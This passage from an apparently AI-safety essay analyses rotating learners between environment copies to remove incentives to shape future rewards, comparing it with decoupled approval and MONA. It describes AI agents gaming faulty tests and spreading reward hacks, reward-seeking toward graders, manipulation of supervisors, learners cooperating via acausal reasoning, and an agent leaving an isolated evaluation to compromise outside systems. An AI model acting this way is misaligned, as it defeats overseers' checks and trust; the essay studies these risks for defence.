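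The threat works only if players are willing to carry it out. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 1 + *g* and a lone cooperator gets −*l*. A player who has just seen the group's first defection may do better to keep cooperating, because this slows the spread of defection. Kandori's theorem therefore requires *l* to be large compared with *g* and the size of the group. Pei notes that *l* must become implausibly large as the group grows, and that a single mistake ends cooperation altogether.

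*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that cooperation need not be so fragile. In the version that Pei describes first, all players see the same random number each round, and some values signal an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. The chance of an amnesty makes the punishment mild enough that players will carry it out, because each additional defector makes less difference when many players are already defecting. A player who is exactly indifferent about starting the spread of defection will therefore prefer to continue it once someone else has started it.

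With such amnesties, cooperation is possible for any positive *g* and *l* and any fixed group size, provided the players are patient enough. Ellison also showed that the players don't need the shared random number. They can instead treat one long game as several interleaved games, so that the rounds of each game are further apart and later rounds count for less.

The patience required depends on the size of the group. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that a discount factor may be high in itself but not relative to the population size.

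### How far this carries over to rotation

If we shift and rescale the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma test to fit Pei's table, *g* and *l* both equal 1. Kandori's condition may then fail in a large group, but Ellison's result doesn't have this restriction. Neither theorem applies directly, because their players meet in pairs and affect each other, whereas a rotated learner affects its successor and is affected by its predecessor. The following calculation, which is not in these sources, adapts Kandori's strategy to rotation.

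Assume that each learner can see the state of a copy before acting, and that it defects permanently once it finds a spoiled copy. In a fixed cycle of N learners, a defection by learner *i* reaches its successor one step later, the next learner a step after that, and learner *i* itself after N steps. If learner *i* keeps defecting, it earns 1/2 on each of the first N steps and −1/2 on every step after that. Had everyone kept cooperating, it would have earned 0 throughout. With a discount factor of δ, defecting doesn't pay if

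δᴺ ≥ 1/2.

In a random order, defection returns much sooner, because the number of defectors roughly doubles at each step until they become common. The last column of the table uses that approximation.

| Learners | Patience needed in a fixed cycle | Patience needed in a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.966 | about 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.993 | about 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | about 0.94 |

A discount factor of 0.99, which is common in reinforcement learning, would be enough to sustain cooperation in a fixed cycle of up to 68 learners. The threat of permanent defection is also credible in such a cycle, because once a learner's only predecessor has switched to it, the learner can't win back that predecessor's cooperation and has nothing to gain by continuing to cooperate.

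Krueger and colleagues' condition that N should exceed the interval T also helps here. In a fixed cycle, the punishment arrives only after N steps, so an outer loop that adds up each learner's rewards over T steps never includes it. In a random order, the punishment can arrive within the interval. With 20 learners and T = 15, a learner that defects throughout the interval earns 7.5 in a fixed cycle but roughly −2.5 in a random order, compared with 0 if everyone had cooperated. Randomising the order separates neighbouring clones, but it also speeds up group-wide retaliation.

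PBT does not have this weakness, because the first learner to defect is the last to be punished. Its successor starts losing reward at once, while the defector keeps collecting reward and so ranks above the learners that its defection harms.

The learners in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test couldn't have followed such a strategy, because they couldn't see the state or remember past rewards. Exploration is another obstacle, since it causes accidental defections. If each of 20 learners defects by accident 1% of the time, at least one does so on about 18% of steps. By the same approximation, with random order and a discount factor of 0.99, Ellison's method would allow an amnesty about once every eight steps, so mistakes would be more frequent than amnesties. Learners would also need a shared signal for the amnesty. They could use the training step counter, but if they knew in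 advance when the amnesty was due, defections shortly before it would go unpunished.

Even a few players who always defect can be enough to prevent cooperation. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study the repeated prisoner's dilemma with anonymous random matching, in groups that may contain players who always take the same action. They prove that cooperation is impossible under a condition on how the number of such players varies. This suggests that including a few fixed learners that always take the action with the best immediate reward could be an easy safeguard for context swapping, though nobody seems to have tested it.

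The result depends on anonymity. Kandori also showed that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry labels, such as a reputation or licence, that change systematically with their behaviour. Wolitzky argues that community enforcement needs punishments aimed at particular people once players may be slightly uncertain about one another, and that such punishments require extensive information and communication. A copy that records who changed what would provide some of that information, so rotated learners should not be able to sign their work.

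These theorems also show only that cooperation *can* be stable. Universal defection is stable too, and there is no obvious reason why learners that start with random policies would end up cooperating.

### Near-identical learners

Cooperation among similar learners might not need retaliation. A learner could reason that its predecessor has nearly the same parameters and faced the same choice, so its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the predecessor cooperated too, even though it can't affect what the predecessor did. AI safety researchers call cooperation based on such reasoning acausal trade. PBT makes such cooperation more plausible because it fills the population with copies of the same few learners.

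This reasoning could lead even a learner that values only its present reward to cooperate. If it expects its predecessor to have made the same choice as itself with probability *a*, cooperating has an expected reward of *a* − 1 and defecting has one of 1/2 − *a*, so cooperating looks better if *a* is above 75%. Rotation worked in the earlier comparison with Newcomb's problem because the prediction concerned an unrelated learner, and a predecessor that is almost a copy of the learner doesn't meet that condition.

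PBT still favours defection in such a population, because a learner that starts defecting still follows a cooperator, as the others do. The learners' similarity matters only to a learner that reasons about what its own choice implies about the others' choices.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions acausal trade as one reason an agent that values only immediate outcomes may still act as if it valued later ones. The usual reply is that myopic training would remove this behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 1/2 in either state, so a learning rule such as REINFORCE makes cooperation less likely on average, whatever reasoning led to it.

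This reply is convincing as long as training continues and cooperating lowers a learner's immediate reward. If two actions bring the same immediate reward, training doesn't favor either, and a learner could choose the one that helps its successor. Training is also slow to correct a learner that almost never tries defecting, and it can't correct one whose parameters are fixed. Some training also only appears myopic. The same essay gives the example of next-word prediction, where training also adjusts a language model's earlier computations to improve later predictions in the same text.

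### What present systems learn to do

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether learning algorithms learn to do a favour that the recipient can't see. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents get a further 1 if both doors are opened within 150 steps. The first agent therefore has to drop the key after using it. The other agent can't tell whether anyone has held the key before.

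Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms, running each one ten times for 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel environments. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random, which did so only a few per cent of the time. Several algorithms stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

When agents could also see their own last action, those trained with a basic policy-gradient method, a relative of REINFORCE, began to open both doors much more often than random agents. The other algorithms still failed with the same information. Seeing the last eight actions worked about as well as seeing one, but shuffling those eight brought success close to zero. The agents seem to have needed the order of events to connect a dropped key with a later reward.

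Success also fell sharply when the two agents took turns moving first in successive episodes, and almost disappeared when the first mover was chosen at random. This is some evidence that varying a learner's successor would make mutual service harder to learn, although changing who moves first is not the same as moving learners between environments.

In one respect, the key task should have been easier than mutual service under rotation. An agent that drops the key after using it gives up almost no reward and can gain 1, whereas a rotated myopic learner gives up 1/2 to serve another and gets nothing back. If most algorithms miss the easier opportunity, small learners trained from scratch are unlikely to discover the harder one. But the algorithms failed at the key task because they couldn't connect the gift with its reward, and one extra piece of information allowed one method to do so. More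 capable learners may not have the same difficulty.

Malenfant and Richards also derived an extra training term that made cooperation more reliable. Reversing its sign made agents compete for the key and avoid dropping it, and Malenfant and Richards suggest that similar methods could discourage harmful cooperation. Such a term would be worth testing on rotated learners, though developers would have to separate the shared part of the reward from the individual part.

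Language-model agents can pick up habits from one another without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code to get round the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could read the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

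Agents of the main model cheated 7% of the time working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

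Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended on the task.

These agents were not serving one another, since a cheat helped whichever agent used it to pass the test, and the agent that wrote it gained nothing when others copied it. The study is still relevant because a rotated agent may inherit its predecessor's files, notes and results along with the environment. If it imitates what it finds, successive agents in the same copy of the environment will behave alike, even if their parameters differ and rotation is working as intended. Training that penalises this imitation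 could eventually weaken it, but Vaid's models had fixed parameters, so they were not trained out of it between rounds.

What passes from one agent to the next seems to strongly affect whether the next one cheats. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Developers who rotate language-model agents could therefore start each agent in a new conversation and remove earlier submissions from the copy it receives, while keeping whatever it needs for its work.

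## Can it work with large models and real environments?

Nobody appears to have published a test of context swapping on a large model or with real users. The only experiments are those Krueger and colleagues reported in 2020, and their largest learner was a small neural network that chose among ten types of article. Any judgement about whether the method would work on larger systems therefore has to rest on how companies train and use them today. Rotation needs separate learners and separate copies of the environment, and large models rarely have either.

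### One model in many places

A company that trains a large language model by reinforcement learning usually trains a single set of weights, so there is only one learner. Many instances of the model act at the same time in different environments, and each update pools what happened in all of them. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of environments at about a million for models trained to work as agents.

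Swapping instances that share weights does not change who benefits later. If one instance improves its copy of the environment and another takes over that copy, the successor has the same habits as its predecessor, and the benefit goes to the same weights. The assortment *r* therefore stays close to 1, but defection wins in the prisoner's dilemma test only if *r* is below 1/2.

How much this matters depends on which part of the training could reveal the incentive. REINFORCE passed the prisoner's dilemma test without any rotation because the inherited state favours neither action. The same is true when one model acts in a thousand copies. GRPO, a common training method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers in a group start from the same state, so the effects of earlier answers on that state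 cannot make one look better than another.

Sharing estimates between copies is a bigger problem for learners that keep running estimates, like the Q-learners. Rotation worked on them because their neighbours changed their favoured actions at different times. If every copy updates a single table of estimates, the favoured action changes everywhere at once. Most cooperation then follows cooperation again, and rotating the instances makes no difference.

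Long tasks raise another difficulty. A language-model agent often receives its reward only at the end of a task, and training credits all the earlier steps with the result. This explicitly rewards early work that helps the agent later, as intended, since a coding agent is supposed to prepare for its later work. Rotation could remove that incentive only by changing models in the middle of the task. An agent would then have less reason to make the tests easier to pass, because its successor would get the benefit, but it would also have less reason to document its code or fix a bug that would cause trouble an hour later.

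Many training environments also reset for every attempt, so no influence outlasts the attempt and rotation has nothing to prevent. Training on stored data hides the incentive in a similar way. Krueger and colleagues call this common but potentially brittle, because developers who don't know why a system behaves well may change the part of training responsible. Rotation is most relevant to systems whose effects carry over from one round of training to the next, such as a recommender that keeps learning from its readers or an assistant retrained on conversations with people it has already influenced.

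### What separate learners would cost

To lower *r*, a company would have to train several sets of weights. Lambert's figures for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, give an idea of the compute required. Beam's reinforcement learning took more than 100 million attempts at tasks and about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours. It used more chips than the pre-training did.

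The number of learners needed depends on how much each may benefit from its own influence. Suppose a change to users' habits keeps its full value for ten days and then disappears, and each learner spends one day at a time with a group of users. A learner that makes the change at a random moment gets half a day's benefit on average before it leaves, or 5% of the total. It then has to stay away for ten days, so ten other learners must fill in for one day each. Eleven runs on Beam's scale would need about 78 million chip-hours, or 115,500 chips for four weeks.

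This estimate does not come from Lambert or from Krueger and colleagues, and neither does the general version. If *x* is the share of the benefit that a learner may collect before it leaves, the population needs at least

N = 1 + 1/(2*x*)

learners. The duration of the influence drops out, because a longer-lasting influence also allows longer stays. Lowering the share from 5% to 1% raises the number of learners from 11 to 51.

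A company could divide a fixed amount of computing among the 11 models, but each would then learn from about 9 million attempts instead of 100 million. It could also freeze the large model and give each learner a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Eleven adapters need little memory, but each needs its own attempts, and Lambert points out that generating attempts takes up much of the computing in reinforcement learning. Sharing the frozen model would not spoil the rotation under PBT, since *r* depends only on how the learners differ. It would make the learners more alike, though, which could matter if they could reason about one another's choices.

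These costs are a problem mainly for the largest models. A company that already runs a modest recommender could probably afford eleven of them.

Some developers do train several large models at once, but for a different reason. In a method that Lambert describes, used for both DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, they first train specialists in separate domains and then use all of them to teach a single student, which learns from their guidance on its own outputs. The specialists would make a poor rotated population, because a specialist in mathematics would gain little from time in an environment built for web browsing. But the final step suggests an untested way to get a single deployable model from a rotated population. A company could train the learners under rotation and then distil them into a student, whose own training would reward it for matching its teachers and not for the later state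 of any environment.

### The outer loops in use today

Without an outer loop, learners trained by ordinary gradient updates or REINFORCE almost always passed the unit tests, and Q-learners failed only when given a specially arranged start. The case for rotation therefore depends largely on whether companies now use anything like PBT.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method fairly close to PBT. It makes many randomly changed versions of a pretrained model's weights, tests them and combines the predictions of the best. Like PBT, it selects among sets of weights, but without rounds of copying during a longer training run. The paper also examines how the results depend on the population size and the share selected.

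A method like this can reveal an incentive to change the environment only if the test lets each version influence what it faces later. The incentive is absent when every version answers the same fixed questions, because no version can make its later questions easier. It would be present, and selection could act on it, if each version spent a month with its own group of users.

The most common outer loop is probably the one engineers run themselves when they train several versions of a model, keep the one with the best results and start the next round from it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* supports treating this as selection. It counts a pattern of thinking as selected if it has influence through deployment, and a developer's choice of which version to release affects that influence as surely as a training update does.

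Such choices select much more weakly than PBT. Choosing the best of 20 runs can at most raise the chance that the chosen model has a trait from 1 in 20 to certainty, which is a little over four doublings. PBT can double the share of a top-ranked trait at every outer step. If a trait starts in one learner out of 100 and always puts the learners that have it at the top, PBT spreads it to the whole population in nine outer steps, and a single run may contain hundreds of these steps.

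The score that engineers look at may also be only loosely related to the trait. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, shows how much difference this makes. If *z* measures how strongly each learner shows a trait, and *w* is the number of copies each learner leaves, scaled to average 1, selection changes the average of *z* by

Cov(*w*, *z*),

the covariance between the two. Suppose the score and the trait have a correlation of 0.3 and both are normally distributed. The best of 20 runs will then have, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations more of the trait than a typical run. With 100 runs to choose from, the figure is only 0.75.

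Weak selection can still add up over repeated rounds. If a company repeated the choice among 20 runs every month for a year, always starting from the last winner, it could move the trait by almost seven standard deviations. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that each round brings as much new variation as the first and that training between rounds doesn't undo the change.

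Under the Price equation, a trait can spread by being correlated with high scores, even if it doesn't cause them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, a small policy trained with GRPO was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation reproduced the trait's observed frequency over training. The trait could not spread if no action showed it at the start. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

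Rotation works by changing the covariance between improving an environment and ranking high. It does not affect traits that make a learner rank high for other reasons. This fits the news recommender example, where an accurate recommender also changed its audience faster.

This suggests a use of rotation that needs far fewer resources. Companies often compare versions of a product by giving each version to a different group of users. If each version keeps its group for several weeks, a version that has made its users more predictable gets credit for that. If the groups change versions every day in a random order, every version serves users whom all the others have also influenced, and the comparison mostly measures how well a version does on the day. This takes few extra resources because the separate sets of weights already exist. The drawback is that the comparison also hides good long-term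 effects, so a recommender that slowly earned its readers' trust would share the credit with its competitors.

### Copies of a world that exists once

A simulation can run in as many copies as the computers allow, but nobody can duplicate a country's readers or a financial market. Krueger and colleagues mention the danger of a system that drives up the value of an asset it holds by publicly predicting a rise. If 20 such systems traded in the same market, they would all face the same price, so rotating them would not separate any system from the effects of its own predictions.

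Rotation might still prevent a system from profiting from its own forecast. The systems could exchange portfolios after each forecast, so that a system that had made a favorable forecast about an asset no longer held it. They would need separate portfolios but could share a market. This would fail if every portfolio contained the asset, since all the systems would then gain from the same false forecast.

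A company with many users can divide them into groups and treat each group as a copy. But people in different groups talk to one another, share links and follow the same accounts, which breaks the condition that copies must not influence each other.

A simple example, which is not from the literature, shows that the method can tolerate some contact between groups, at least if the effects of that contact spread evenly. Suppose a learner gives up a reward of 1/2 to improve one of 20 groups permanently by 1 per visit, and a tenth of that improvement spreads evenly to the other 19 groups. The learner visits each of those groups once before it returns, and collects a total of 0.1 from the improvement. Its gain before returning would exceed the 1/2 it gave up only if more than half of the improvement spread. Under PBT, the part that spreads evenly gives it no advantage.

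The company could reduce contact between groups by putting people who live near each other, or who already talk to each other, in the same group. But the groups would then differ more in their interests from the start, and Krueger and colleagues attributed the poor learning in the news recommender to differences between copies. Random groups would be alike, but their members would have many contacts in other groups.

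Copies on a company's own computers can leak too. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Rotation can be awkward for personal assistants even when the copies are separate. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it makes the user dependent on addictive games, the user's preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings rise. Under rotation, each user would get a different assistant every day. The new assistant would need notes about the user to be useful, but each assistant could pass on its habits through those notes. Without notes, the user would have to start over every day. A user's habit of playing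 addictive games may also last for years, much longer than any practical rotation cycle.

### Does moving learners around encourage reward-seeking?

Rotation exposes a learner to more situations than a single environment would, which could encourage reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not its developers intended it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait of a model more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

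*Physics of RL*, an essay, uses a simpler mathematical model to show how variety could have this effect. In the model, each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to that task. Both improve with practice, and practice in one environment carries over to others to some extent. If reasoning about reward carries over well, practice in every environment strengthens it, while a task-specific skill gets most of its practice in one environment. With enough different environments, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it was rare at first.

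The result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage in skill on average and carries over at least as well as the direct skills do. *Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve a reward-seeker's performance on it.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the user or developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how the copies then wrote code showed whose preference the model followed.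 Later versions followed the grader more, but there was no comparable trend when other authorities conflicted with each other.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat this on an open model, Olmo 3, which found no such effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, which would fit the theory, but a single failed replication can't establish that.

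Rotation probably adds little of the relevant variety. If practice carries over additively, as *Physics of RL* assumes, training in *n* environments speeds up learning a skill by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*c*, where *c* is the fraction of practice that carries over from one environment to another. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Training | Speed-up for reasoning about reward | Speed-up for task skills |
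|---|---|---|
| 20 quite different tasks (*c* = 0.5 and 0.1) | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 nearly identical copies (*c* = 0.99 and 0.95) | 19.8 | 19.1 |

When the tasks differ, reasoning about reward improves 3.6 times as much as the task skills do. When the environments are nearly identical copies, the two improve almost equally, so moving between copies is much like practising longer in one. The effect would grow if the copies drifted apart, as they did in the news recommender. Adding a few versions of one environment should hardly matter for a model that already trains in a million.

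Reward-seeking could also weaken rotation if the model is wrong about which actions will be rewarded. Rotation changes which actions are rewarded, and a simple learner adjusts because training reinforces those actions. A reward-seeking model, however, acts on what it *believes* will be rewarded. If it wrongly believed that it would return to the same users tomorrow, it might try to influence them today for later reward, and it would stop only once training had corrected the belief or the behaviour. In the o3 experiment, researchers changed what the model did by changing what it believed about its grader, so this is more than a theoretical possibility.

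### Decoupled approval

Two other methods try to cut the link between an action and the reward it produces, and both work with a single set of weights. In 2020, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed the first, decoupled approval, for cases where an agent's action changes the feedback on that action.

REALab, their simulated test platform, models such cases physically by storing the reward in objects in the agent's own world, for example as the distance between two blocks. In ordinary simulations, the agent can't touch the channel that delivers the reward. An agent in REALab can collect apples, as its designers want, or push one of the blocks and change the reward it receives.

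Under decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for a rating of another, drawn independently from the same policy, and learns only from that rating. Suppose a supervisor rates honest answers 1 and manipulative answers 0, but receiving a manipulative answer lifts the supervisor's mood and raises the next rating by 3 points. In ordinary training, a manipulative answer gets 3 and an honest one gets 1, so the agent learns to manipulate.

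Now let the agent manipulate with probability *p* and ask about a separate answer each time. Its ratings average

honest answers: 1 + 3*p*

manipulative answers: 3*p*.

Honesty's rating is higher by 1 whatever the value of *p*. The good mood raises both ratings equally, just as the inherited state in the prisoner's dilemma raised the reward for both actions.

A form of rotation could have the same effect here, even with one set of weights, if the raters were swapped and the learners stayed where they were. Each instance of the model would answer one supervisor and have its answer rated by another. The second supervisor's mood would depend on an answer that a different instance had drawn independently. By the same arithmetic, that mood would again favour neither kind of answer.

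Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can judge an action that nobody has carried out. That may be easy for a coding style but very hard for a business strategy. The method also assumes that an agent's influence does not favour particular answers. The formal framework behind REALab allows the distortion to depend on what the agent asks about, in which case the protection can fail. If manipulation raised the supervisor's ratings of manipulative answers by 3 points and left the ratings of honest ones unchanged, manipulative answers would average 3*p*, where *p* is how often the agent manipulates, and honest answers would average 1. Training would still suppress manipulation in an agent that manipulated less than a third of the time, but would reinforce it in one that did so more often.

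An outer loop could also undo the protection. The extra points cancel when training compares two answers by the same agent, but not when it compares two agents. In the first example, an agent's average rating is 1 + 2*p*, so PBT would copy an agent that always manipulates, which averages 3, over an honest one, which averages 1. A company that used decoupled approval would therefore have to rank its models on something they had not influenced, or rotate them between supervisors before each rating.

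### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method from Farquhar and colleagues, deals with plans that extend over several steps. It trains each step only on that step's reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The actual later outcomes do not affect the training of earlier steps.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes code that has to pass them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, weak tests make the later code more likely to pass, so training rewards the agent for writing weak tests. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the tests depends only on how the overseer rates them when the agent submits them. The overseer doesn't have to recognize this strategy, as long as it doesn't actively prefer weak tests.

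Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, including two-step tasks for language models and a simulated world where an agent could tamper with a sensor. MONA prevented multi-step strategies for gaming the reward that ordinary reinforcement learning produced.

An overseer's main advantage over rotation is the ability to tell good investments from bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 1/2, so approval that adds more than 1/2 makes it worthwhile, and the overseer can decide case by case whether to give it. An overseer could reward a coding agent for good documentation but not for easy tests, whereas rotation removes the reward for both.

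This also makes MONA dependent on the overseer's foresight. If a useful step looks pointless to the overseer, the agent won't learn to take it, and a system trained on real outcomes may outperform it. That gives companies a commercial reason to return to training on outcomes. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer within a single step, which is closer to the problem that decoupled approval addresses. Rotation doesn't require anyone to judge whether an influence is good or bad, so it may be more useful where nobody can, such as in a feed that makes millions of small choices a day.

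MONA also does not protect against selection between finished models. If engineers train ten models with MONA and keep the one that gets the best results on long tasks, later outcomes again determine which early habits survive. The engineers would be choosing among only ten candidates, but they would be using the signal that MONA had removed from training. Rotation could help at that stage. The engineers would already have ten separate sets of weights, which they could move between groups of users, or between stages of a task, during the comparison.
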